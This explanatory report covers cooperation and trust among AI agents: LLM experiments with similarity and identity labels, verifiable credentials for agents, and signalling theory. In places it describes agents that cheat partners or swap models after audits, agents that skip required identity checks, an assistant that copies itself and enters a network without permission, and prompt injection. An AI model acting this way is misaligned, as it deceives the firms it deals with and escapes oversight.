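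Haiku's calculation also depends on what the score means. Haiku calculated 1.4 as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, assuming that a partner who doesn't match will do the opposite. Under that assumption, *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.2, and the gap between them exceeds one half only for scores above 75%. More often, the models assumed that a partner who doesn't match defects, which lowers the threshold to 50%. The label "70% similar" is therefore a reason to defect under the first assumption and to cooperate under the second.

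Goodwill seems to have played little part. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave. By its classification, self-interest was important for every model at every score, and concern for the two players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Changing the payoffs also had roughly the effect the theory predicts. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10 instead of 2, three of the five models they retested came close to full cooperation at scores of only 10% to 30%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply to cooperation at a score of 50%.

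Other changes reduced cooperation more. When the prompt described how different the partner was instead of how similar ("30% different" rather than "70% similar"), Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. In a three-player game in which players could pay into a common pool, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. If an agent is 50% similar to each of two partners, there is only a 25% chance that both will make the same choice it does.

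### Scores that measure nothing

The scores in that experiment had no basis. In the next experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test a score had supposedly come from. The ten tests covered subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and decision theory. Two were controls, in which an outside process had flipped coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score was the share of results that matched, so it carried no information about how either agent decides.

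Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the label based on random sequences much as they did to the other labels. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as noise, but when the sequences matched completely, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

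They then computed real scores from the models' answers and let the models play each other. With scores from a test of moral choices, the average payoff was 1.73, where 2 is mutual cooperation and 1 is mutual defection. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers differed widely, the average was 1.02. The models and the game were the same both times, so the choice of test determined whether the models cooperated.

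The better result hides the fact that GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five players, had defected at every score. On the tests of moral choices, personality and decision theory, every pair of models scored at least 62%, above the threshold of one half. The other models' scores with GPT-5.4 mini therefore seemed to justify cooperating with it, even though it was going to defect. It was in effect a falsebeard, although nobody had designed it to deceive.

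Letting the agents judge their similarity for themselves did not help. A model that read another's answers and reasoning tended to rate the two as very similar, even on Humanity's Last Exam. A supplier could exploit this just by using an agent whose explanations sound familiar. A similarity score is useful to the manufacturer only if it compares how the two agents act in the kind of deal they are about to make, as the result of Oesterheld and colleagues assumes.

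### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A model's name is a cruder label than a score, and its effects are harder to predict. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a two-player, 20-round public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put some of them into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed therefore left its contributor 0.2 points worse off and gave the partner 0.8. An agent that believed its partner was a copy of itself, and treated its own choice as evidence of what its partner would choose, should have contributed everything.

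Some models were told in the prompt that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if they had been told they were playing themselves. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, all four contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round if told the same thing.

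Long and Teplica suspect that the cooperative players became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves, but the models rarely commented on playing themselves, so the cause is uncertain. When reworded prompts no longer repeated the partner's name every round or asked for reasoning, the increase for selfish pairs shrank to about half a point at most, and for two models it became a decrease. In a third experiment, each model actually played three copies of itself. With the cooperative instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew this, the opposite of its first result.

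### Labels that split a group

In all of these games an agent can gain by cheating, but Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, such as Gemma and Qwen, into groups that succeeded or failed together. In one game the group had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other it had to remove members one at a time, by a two-thirds vote, until only a few were left. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

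Some groups saw no information about model families, some saw each agent's true family, and others saw shuffled family names, so that every agent had a false one. Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent adopted the vote of an agent that had written to it, looked for clusters of agents that followed each other's votes, and compared these clusters with the labels.

The clusters matched the visible labels in all 24 settings with true or false labels. In the 12 settings without labels, no factions formed along family lines. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the clusters in the removal game scored 0.55 to 0.76 with true labels, 0.55 to 0.69 with false ones and at most 0.08 without any. Factions also formed when colours such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names, so the reputations of the model families cannot fully explain them. When asked which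 family they belonged to, models with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and gave their true family in 11%.

The factions made the groups slower and less successful. Groups with true labels needed on average 30% more rounds and 55% more text to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. These success rates are averages over five combinations of game and group size, excluding the removal game with 25 agents, where groups almost always failed even without labels. The drop varied widely. In the leader election with 9 agents, success fell from 100% to 96%, while in the removal game with 12, it fell from 82.5% to 50%. Labels also reduced accuracy on difficult science questions, from 82% to 75%, when groups of 9 elected a leader to answer them.

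Both games may have made factions especially likely. Agents had to decide whom to support or remove, and besides messages, the prompts gave them only a number for each agent and, in some groups, a label. A family name was the easiest thing to build a coalition around. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a much weaker effect in a different kind of test. Models conformed to a majority of their peers 13.3% of the time when the prompt gave no identities and 16.4% when the majority belonged to their own family, a difference that was not statistically significant.

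### Why the same kind of label helps and harms

Without a similarity label, two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma would mostly defect, so adding one can't reduce cooperation much. The groups in the experiment by Del Giudice and colleagues already had a common goal and mostly reached it without labels, so labels could hardly improve their results.

A family name also divides a whole group into insiders and outsiders, whereas a similarity score describes only one pair. In a group of 12 with four equal families, each agent shares its family name with two others and differs from the remaining nine. It therefore learns mostly that the others are different, and this framing made some of the models tested by Kundu and colleagues stop cooperating.

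How strongly agents favour their own group also depends on whether they have a payoff of their own at stake. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When the agents could keep nothing for themselves, the group name alone typically moved the split by about 6 points in favour of their own group. When they could keep points, the effect fell to about 2. This fits the strong factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' games, where agents had no payoff of their own to protect.

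Past behaviour mattered more than the label once giving left the giver with less. After agents spent ten rounds seeing how the groups treated each other, favouritism rose by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models that Chen tested. Three of the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, hardly responded to a label alone. Agents may therefore form factions over labels alone less often as models improve, although Del Giudice and colleagues have not tested these models in their games.

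### Hiding identity from the agents

Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding model names from the agents but not from the orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks and passes on messages. The orchestrator could use the names to choose a model for a task or to trace a fault. The agents would receive only information relevant to the work, such as which of them can run code.

The case for hiding names is strong for a firm that runs all the agents itself. Hiding them has almost no downside, and it prevented factions in every setting that Del Giudice and colleagues tried. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found a related benefit in debates between models. When they removed the marks that showed an agent which answers were its own and which came from a peer, the agents relied more on an argument's content and less on its source. Hiding names could also make it harder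 for agents of one family to collude against everyone else, a risk that Kundu and colleagues raise for similarity signals.

The manufacturer and the supplier are in a different position, because without any label their agents defect on each other again. The manufacturer also needs to know which firm it is dealing with, and neither firm runs an orchestrator that the other has reason to trust. They could hide the model's name and still reveal the firm's, since the harm in the experiments came from labels that sorted agents into groups, and the experiments did not test the names of accountable owners. A mediator like the one that Oesterheld and colleagues imagine could also compare the two agents privately and give each firm a single number for how alike they are. Both firms would have to let the mediator examine the policies that they hide from each other, and each would have to believe the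 number.

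## How a verifiable credential is issued and checked

A mediator that compares two firms' agents could put the result in a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement by an issuer about a holder. Each firm could then check the signature to confirm that the result came from the mediator and that nobody had changed it, though this would not show whether the comparison was done well.

### Keys and identifiers

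Suppose the supplier wants a credential for its sales agent. It first generates a key pair, two linked long numbers called the private key and the public key. The agent signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the matching private key and that the message hasn't changed since, but can't sign messages with the public key.

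The credential must also identify the agent. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates without asking a central registry, such as "did:agent:123456789abcdefghi". Looking up the name returns a document with the agent's public keys and usually an address for messages. The document contains no personal or company details, so the supplier can publish it safely. But anyone who could replace its keys could pose as the supplier's agent. Many designs therefore keep these documents on a distributed ledger, a record maintained by several organisations that no single one can secretly rewrite.

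*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed system for identifying agents, gives each agent two key pairs. The agent signs its everyday messages with an operational key. The firm that set up the agent keeps an administrative key, which it needs to change the agent's DID document. If someone steals the operational key, the firm can replace it without changing the agent's identifier.

Anyone can create as many DIDs as they like, so a new one is no evidence of anything. It becomes useful when an issuer the manufacturer trusts makes a statement about its owner.

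### What an issuer can check

The supplier's agent sends the issuer, perhaps a testing laboratory, a signed request listing the claims it wants in the credential. In the design of Xu and colleagues, the issuer first confirms who runs the agent, using a trusted registry or a website whose ownership it can verify. It then sends test queries to the tools the agent is supposed to have and runs standard tests of the agent's skills. To find out which model the agent uses, the issuer sends it a new prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text the model produces. A dishonest supplier could get around the watermark test by forwarding the prompt to the watermarked model and using a cheaper model for everything else.

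Chan and colleagues list four kinds of property that a certificate could cover:

- **Tools.** Some tools could make an agent more reliable, such as a device that lets it make binding commitments.
- **Capabilities, including any changes made after training.** A stronger agent may find it easier to take over a weaker one by prompt injection, so a firm might want its agent to deal only with agents that are no stronger.
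- **Autonomy.** An agent whose actions a person regularly reviews may be more trustworthy, though this isn't always so.
- **Handling of sensitive information.** An agent might, for example, delete a partner's confidential data after using it.

Only the tools bear directly on the prisoner's dilemma, because a tool for making binding commitments can change what an agent gains by cheating. An agent could have the other three properties and still ship the cheaper grade. Chan and colleagues advise issuers to certify only what they can feasibly know, and think it may be hard to put useful limits on how likely an agent is to ever break a safety rule. Checking other properties, such as whether an agent has ever dealt with a particular other agent, may be possible but too intrusive.

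### The signed statement

If the checks succeed, the issuer writes the results into a credential and signs it with its own private key. The table shows a short credential for the supplier's agent. The test result comes from an example by Xu and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

| Part of the credential | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The DID of a testing laboratory |
| Subject | did:agent:123456789abcdefghi |
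| Claim | Scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, version 0.2.1, a test of planning and tool use |
| Evidence | A link to the full test report |
| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 |
| Status | The credential's position in the laboratory's revocation list |
| Signature | A number computed from all of the above with the laboratory's private key |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, defines the format in its Verifiable Credentials Data Model. The basic unit is a claim, which is a statement about a subject. The subject can be a person, an animal or an abstract concept. With a common format, the manufacturer's software can find the issuer, subject and dates in a credential from any issuer. The format doesn't specify what an issuer has to test before signing.

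The supplier may not want to show everything in a credential. Van der Hiel, announcing the standard for the W3C, said that holders can choose to show a verifier only part of a credential. In one common method of selective disclosure, the issuer adds a random number to each claim, computes a short digital fingerprint of the two together, and signs the list of fingerprints. The supplier's agent later reveals one claim with its random number. The manufacturer's agent recomputes the fingerprint and looks for it in the signed list. The random numbers prevent the manufacturer's agent from discovering the hidden claims by testing guesses against the list.

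Selective disclosure protects trade secrets, but it also lets a supplier leave out bad results. A supplier can also withhold whole credentials, since the holder chooses which ones to present. A manufacturer that wants to see a particular test result has to ask for it and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

### Presenting and checking the credential

A credential is easy to copy, so the supplier's agent must also prove that the credential is its own. The manufacturer's agent sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The supplier's agent then uses its operational key to sign a message containing the nonce and the credential. A thief who recorded an earlier presentation can't reuse it, because the next nonce will be different.

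The manufacturer's agent then looks up the supplier's DID, takes the public key from the document and checks the signature on the message. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It also confirms that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, that the issuer's signature matches the credential, that the subject of the credential is the agent presenting it, and that the credential hasn't expired. The supplier's agent can make the same checks on the manufacturer's credentials. Neither agent has to contact the issuer, so the issuer need not learn who is negotiating with whom.

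A nonce doesn't stop an impostor who passes the challenge on to the real supplier's agent and returns its answer. To prevent this, the signed answer must also name the recipient or the request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a draft standard that does this: the agent signs the address, time and type of each request together with the nonce.

Many agents in use today prove much less. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that firms often give their agents long-lived API keys and bearer tokens, which work like passwords for software. Anyone who obtains a copy of one can use it, and firms often leave copies unprotected in configuration files and logs.

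### Expiry and revocation

An issuer can revoke a credential if it learns that a claim was false or is no longer true. In the W3C's method, the issuer publishes a long list with one bit for each credential and changes the bit from 0 to 1 to revoke it. Verifiers download the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which credential they are checking. Short validity periods also limit how long a false or outdated credential can be used, without requiring a list, but the issuer has to renew credentials more often, and a renewal means little unless the issuer repeats the tests.

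Credentials support cooperation better when false ones are revoked quickly. If a fraudulent agent can cheat 500 other holders, gaining 1 each time, only an extra cost of over 500 will deter it. If the issuer revokes the credential after ten meetings, an extra cost of just over 10 is enough, and the agent also loses the credential's benefits afterwards. This works only if cheated partners report the fraud, others check the revocation list, and the fraudulent agent can't get a new credential under another name.

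### What a successful check proves

A successful check proves that the holder of the issuer's key signed the credential, that nobody has altered it since, and that the presenter currently has the subject's private key. The dates and the revocation list show that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it.

A credential can pass verification even if the claim in it is false. Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing off a false identity in their system, but they assume that issuers do their work correctly. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, an agent can vouch for itself by publishing a signed card that lists its skills. The signature shows who published the card, but no third party has checked the list. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a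 malicious agent could win most tasks by exaggerating its skills, without faking its identity.

A valid credential does not prove that the agent the issuer tested is the one now running. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Its certificate remains valid, although the auditors never saw the updated model. Ruling this out requires further proof, such as signed evidence from secure hardware.

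Xu and colleagues try to narrow this gap with tests run when the agents meet. The manufacturer's agent might ask the supplier's agent to summarise a new text, look up the date and compute a fingerprint of the text, all within a time limit. The two can also compare fingerprints of their conversation to check that neither has lost part of it. These tests show that the supplier's agent is working and can use its tools, but an agent that intends to cheat will usually pass them too.

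Even a true and up-to-date credential doesn't show how the agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a certificate, but not its "content", meaning the model, its instructions and its intentions. An attacker can use prompt injection to change an agent's goals just after the agent passes every check. Without any attack, the supplier's agent still gains by cheating a cooperative partner.

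### What the credential refers to

The phrase "the supplier's agent" could refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent as a firm has configured it, the program running at a given moment, and the authority that a person or firm has delegated to it.

A credential for a model applies to every firm that uses the same weights, including those that cheat. A credential for a configuration also covers the agent's instructions and tools, but the supplier can edit these at any time. A credential for a running program identifies exactly what is answering, but the program may exist for only one task, so the manufacturer may never meet it again. Chan and colleagues would give each agent instance its own identifier, because each has its own user, tools and history, and two instances of the same agent can behave differently.

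Copying makes it hard to identify a single agent. If the supplier copies its agent together with the private key, both copies can answer a challenge correctly, and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. The supplier could instruct one copy to honour its bargains and the other to cheat. Hardware that never releases the key can tie the key to one machine, but agents with different instructions could still use it on that machine.

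One proposal that Otsuka and colleagues describe puts a fingerprint of the model's weights into the DID document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Suppliers would then need new credentials after every improvement, and a dishonest supplier could still swap the model and leave the old fingerprint in place unless something checked the model actually running.

Courtney and colleagues propose the Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties an agent to an internet domain name that its operator controls. Each change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new certificate, which both go into a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The domain stays the same, so the agent's reputation can carry over from one version to the next. If the domain passes to a new operator, the registry must revoke the old registration. The log proves which version the supplier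 declared and when, but not that the supplier declared every change. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work.

The manufacturer usually gains most from identifying the firm behind the agent, because the firm receives the gain and can pay a penalty whichever copy or version of the agent cheats. A domain name alone is weak evidence of the firm's identity. In another example from Courtney and colleagues, a payment agent must decide whether to send $50,000 to an invoicing agent at a plausible web address. The usual website certificate proves only that someone controls the address, and an impostor can get one for a look-alike name. ANS therefore lets operators add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation that stays the same across all its domains.

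In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link from an agent's actions to a human principal "thin" identity. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which separates agents from each other as actors with stable goals, because principals can't control everything their agents do. In their opening story, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with agents from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one made the decision.

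Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI agents, whose every legal act must carry the company's digital certificate. The company's assets could be seized without anyone having to decide how many agents were involved. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to share the certificate only with agents that have the same goals, because they could lose those assets if they chose badly.

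Linking an agent to a firm is harder if the agent passes work to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Each handoff should narrow what the next agent may do. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets everyone in such a chain trace the permission back to the original principal.

### What happened when language models ran the checks

In November 2025, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues reported a working prototype in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*. They simulated two organisations with two agents each, using the software frameworks LangChain and AutoGen. A public test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia held the DID documents.

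Each organisation had one agent that issued credentials. The other agent started with a basic credential that identified it only as an agent of that organisation. It presented this to the issuing agent to get a fuller credential. Agents from the two organisations then connected over A2A and checked each other's fuller credentials. Ordinary software computed and verified the signatures, but the language models decided what to do next, following the procedure described in their instructions.

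Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues ran the procedure inside each organisation 100 times per model, and the meeting between organisations ten times per model. Agents based on GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly all the meetings and nearly all the runs inside the AutoGen organisation. Their success rate was low inside the LangChain organisation, although the instructions were largely identical. Some agents forgot data they had already received, or identified each other and then kept waiting indefinitely for more. In several cases a model left out a required field or misspelled an attribute while passing on a credential, so the signature no longer matched.

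One failure was a security breach. An agent failed to prove its identity, and the two agents agreed that checking in one direction was enough to go ahead with issuing a credential, although their instructions required both. This happened because the models were able to skip a check, even though the cryptography was intact. A dishonest agent could try to cause the same failure by arguing that a check is unnecessary.

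The models in the prototype are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also warn that their results depend heavily on how they built the system. But even with newer models, there is little reason to have a language model run a fixed sequence of checks. Looking up identifiers and running the signing tools took under 1% of the total time, and the models took most of the rest. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the routine steps into ordinary code and let the model decide which credentials to share and how to interpret free-text claims.

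### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The general format for credentials is finished, but most standards for agents are still drafts. Version 2.0 of the W3C's data model for verifiable credentials became a standard in May 2025, one of seven reported in Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. It applies to all kinds of credentials, including diplomas and company licences.

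In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. In it, NIST asked firms how they use agents, which standards they follow and what new problems agents bring. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk on a planned demonstration project. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still carries a request for comments and lists a draft project description among the later steps.

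One of several proposals before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, treats agents like other running programs and gives them short-lived certificates. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the proposal in April 2026, its security section still read "TODO Security". The payments company Block already uses a combination of the existing standards the proposal builds on.

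Courtney and colleagues also submitted ANS to the IETF as an independent proposal, not through a working group. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, with statements of support from Cloudflare, Cisco, Salesforce and others. The domain registrar GoDaddy already runs an agent registry based on ANS. The project's site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts under active development, and adds that ANS establishes identity while applications "still decide what a peer may do". The Linux Foundation says that ANS will support both DIDs and Legal Entity Identifiers, but Legal Entity Identifiers are optional in the April draft.

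Standards for payments by agents are developing separately. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues mention AP2, which adds payments to A2A. For consumers, NIST reports early work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, on ways to link an agent's credentials to its user.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys.

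Every verifier also needs a list of trusted issuers. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should draw it up, but suggest adapting the European Union's rules on electronic identity, under which authorities monitor those that issue credentials to people and companies and share lists of the ones they trust. In March 2026 a W3C community group published a draft format for such lists, *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9*. An industry association could use it to sign a statement that it recognises a laboratory as an issuer, and the manufacturer's agent could check that statement like any other credential. The manufacturer would still have to decide whether to trust the association.

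## When a certificate tells honest agents from dishonest ones

The supplier's certificate may carry a valid signature from a laboratory the manufacturer trusts, but it is useless as evidence of honesty if a dishonest supplier could have got the same one just as easily. Economists worked out in the 1970s that whether such a mark is informative depends on how difficult or expensive it is for those who shouldn't have it to get one.

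### Hidden quality and costly signals

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars, where sellers know about defects that buyers can't see. Component suppliers can face the same problem. Suppose a good component costs 7 to make and is worth 10 to a buyer, while a poor one costs 2 and is worth 4. If 40% of components are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of 6.4. Makers of good components would lose 0.6 on each one, so they stop selling. Buyers then realise that only poor components are left and pay at most 4. Akerlof called this a market for "lemons", American slang for defective cars. Buyers and sellers lose the gain of 3 they could have shared on each good component.

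A maker of good components can show that they are good by doing something that makers of poor ones wouldn't copy. Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can raise a graduate's wage even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one. Less able people could earn the degree too, but for them the higher wage wouldn't be worth the effort.

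Suppose a laboratory certificate raises the price of a component from 4 to 10. A good maker spends 7 to make each component and 1 to certify it, so it earns 10 − 7 − 1 = 2 with the certificate and can't sell at a profit without it. A poor maker spends 2 to make each component, but certifying it costs 8 because the maker has to throw away many batches before a sample passes. It earns 10 − 2 − 8 = 0 with the certificate and 4 − 2 = 2 without it, so it doesn't apply. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types send different signals. If certification cost everyone 1 per component, poor makers would get certified too and buyers would learn nothing from the certificate. A stable outcome in which both types send the same signal is a pooling equilibrium.

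A certificate separates honest agents from dishonest ones if the burden of getting it exceeds the benefit of having it for dishonest agents but not for honest ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma this condition is harder to meet, because a dishonest agent gains more from a certificate than an honest one does. Suppose the certificate works as a conditional label and all its other holders are honest. In each meeting with another holder, the certificate raises an honest agent's payoff from 1 to 2 and a dishonest agent's from 1 to 3, so it must cost the dishonest agent more than 2 per meeting to keep it out. Over 500 meetings, the certificate may cost an honest firm up to 500 and must cost a dishonest one over 1,000. The lower threshold for conditional labels, an extra cost of just over 1 per meeting, is enough to deter dishonesty only if the firm can still choose how its agent behaves, because it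 can then keep the certificate and make its agent honest.

### Agents that advertise their own skills

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that offer their services to each other. In the paper's opening example, a planning agent reviewing a contract looks for another agent to summarise the clauses on who compensates whom. It finds one that lists this skill but runs on a cheaper model, and the summary it gets back is written in fluent legal prose but mixes up the parties. Protocols such as A2A let an agent list a skill but have no field for how often it succeeds, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one publish the same advertisement.

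Mittal proves that while advertising is free and nobody checks it, no choice of words can help callers tell good agents from poor ones. If one message won more trust than another, every agent would switch to it, and the difference would disappear. Callers can therefore only treat all agents as average. In the paper's simulation, good agents succeed 92% of the time and poor ones 55%, so callers in a market with equal numbers of each would treat every agent as 73.5% reliable. A firm that pays to make its agent more reliable gets no more work or money for it, so no firm pays, and eventually all the agents are poor.

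A test that lowers poor agents' payoffs more than good agents' can help callers tell them apart again. Let *g* be what a poor agent gains when callers take it for a good one. Mittal shows that a separating equilibrium exists exactly when passing the test lowers a good agent's payoff by at most *g* and a poor agent's by more than *g*. In the simulation, *g* is 0.37, the difference between the two success rates. A test that lowers the payoff by 0.05 for good agents and 0.40 for poor ones would work. A good agent would end up with 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, and a poor one with 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, which is less than the 0.55 it gets by admitting it is poor.

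The paper is theoretical. Mittal ran no language model and chose all the success rates, so the simulation illustrates the proofs without testing them. It does show how much agent quality and checking could matter when agents pass work along. If five poor agents handle a task in turn, each with a 55% chance of success, and all must succeed, the result is right only 5% of the time. With good agents and a check at each step that catches half of the errors, the result is right more than 80% of the time.

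The extra cost to poor agents can come from tests or from reputation. A caller can set a task whose answer it already knows, or an independent party can run the tests once for many callers. Reputation adds a later cost, because an agent caught overclaiming loses the benefit of callers' future trust. Mittal puts this loss at roughly *g* × *p* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), where *g* is the gain from overclaiming, *p* is the chance of detection in each period and *δ* is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. If *δ* is 0.9 and *p* is 20%, the loss is 1.8 times the gain, which is enough to deter overclaiming. If *p* is only 10%, the loss is 0.9 times the gain, so reputation alone isn't enough.

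Certification by a skill test works much better for competence than for conduct. A skilled agent that plans to cheat passes the test as easily as an honest one, so the test does not deter it. Deterrence requires a penalty that depends on what the agent does after the test, such as the loss of a deposit or of its reputation.

Mittal is also mostly concerned with agents that are mistaken about their abilities rather than lying. A penalty for overclaiming won't deter an agent that sincerely believes it can do the job, but a large enough penalty might make its principal test the agent before advertising it.

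### A market with both kinds of evidence

A seller pays for a certificate before the sale, while reputation penalizes a dishonest seller afterwards. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied a market where every seller can use either. They collected 960,029 fixed-price listings of Pokémon trading cards from 60,386 sellers on eBay's US site between June and December 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which a buyer can't verify from a listing.

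A seller can pay a grading company to inspect the card. Sellers had done so in 4% of listings. In another 33%, they described its condition themselves, at no cost, with words such as "near mint" in the title. In the remaining 63%, they made no claim about condition. Each seller also has a public record of feedback from buyers, which Kido and Ohtsubo combined into a single reputation score.

Paid grading was most common for valuable cards from sellers with weak reputations. Sellers with strong reputations made more claims of their own, mainly about cheaper cards. The card value at which grading replaced sellers' own claims rose with the seller's reputation.

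Kido and Ohtsubo also estimate that for cards sold on the seller's own word, one extra point of reputation (a little less than a standard deviation) was associated with a price about 8% higher relative to the market. This makes sense if buyers believe a claim more when the seller has more to lose. For professionally graded cards, an extra point was associated with a price about 7% lower. Under their theory, reputation should have no effect here, because the grade is equally credible whoever sells the card. They think sellers with strong reputations accept smaller margins on graded cards to sell more of them.

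### How far a seller's word can go

Kido and Ohtsubo explain the pattern with a signalling model. A good card is worth *V* and a bad one is worth nothing. The seller knows which kind a card is, but buyers know only that 30% are good, so they pay 0.3*V* for a card without a claim. A seller can claim for free that a card is good. If the claim is false, buyers find out after the sale and the seller loses future business worth 0.5 times the seller's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. Professional grading costs 0.2, and bad cards never pass.

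Take a seller with a reputation of 0.8, who loses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by making a false claim. If buyers believe the claim, a seller with a bad card gets *V* − 0.4 by lying and 0.3*V* by saying nothing. Lying doesn't pay as long as

*V* − 0.4 < 0.3*V*, which means *V* < 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57.

Below this boundary, only sellers with good cards claim to have them, so buyers believe the claim completely and nobody needs to pay for grading.

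Above it, some sellers with bad cards start to lie, and buyers pay less for a claimed card as a result. The price settles where lying and saying nothing are equally profitable, at 0.3*V* + 0.4. If it were any higher, more sellers would lie and buyers would trust the claim less. The owner of a good card also gets only 0.3*V* + 0.4 for an honest claim, compared with *V* − 0.2 after paying for grading. Grading is the better choice when

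*V* − 0.2 > 0.3*V* + 0.4, which means *V* > 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

The table shows what the seller gets for a card below, between and above the two boundaries.

| What the seller gets | *V* = 0.4 | *V* = 0.7 | *V* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any card, no claim | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Bad card, false claim that buyers fully believe | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Good card, free claim | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.70 at most |
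| Good card, paid grading | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

There is a little fraud between the boundaries. At *V* = 0.7, about 6% of sellers with bad cards lie, and a card claimed to be good has an 87% chance of being good. The owner of a good card loses 0.09 because of the liars. This is less than the grading fee, so the owner accepts the loss instead of paying for grading.

Both boundaries rise with the seller's reputation. For a seller with no reputation, the lower boundary is zero, because the seller loses nothing by making a false claim and buyers have no reason to believe any claim. Such a seller should get every good card graded if it is worth more than about 0.29. For a seller with a perfect reputation, the boundaries are about 0.71 and 1.

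Grading can also help newcomers build a reputation. In a version of the model with repeated sales, honest sales raise a seller's reputation and false claims lower it. If cards are worth 0.5 and there is no grading, sellers who start with a reputation below 0.2 have so little to lose that they lie often, and their reputation falls to zero. With grading, they can sell their good cards from the start without buyers having to trust them. Once their reputation reaches 0.3, they can stop paying the grading fee and rely on their own claims.

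The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The rising boundary in the listings fits the model, but Kido and Ohtsubo observed which signals sellers chose without varying them, so something else about sellers with strong reputations could explain part of the pattern. They also didn't follow individual sellers over time, so the newcomers' move from grading to reputation remains a prediction.

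### From trading cards to AI agents

Reputation can back small claims, but large ones need a certificate, because the gain from a lie grows with the value of the deal while the reputation at risk stays the same. If an order is ten times as large, every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is ten times as large, and cheating a cooperative partner brings an extra 10 instead of 1. If the supplier's reputation is worth 5 in future business, its agent has a reason to be honest about the small order and to cheat on the large one. The manufacturer could therefore accept the supplier's word up to some order size and ask for independent evidence above it.

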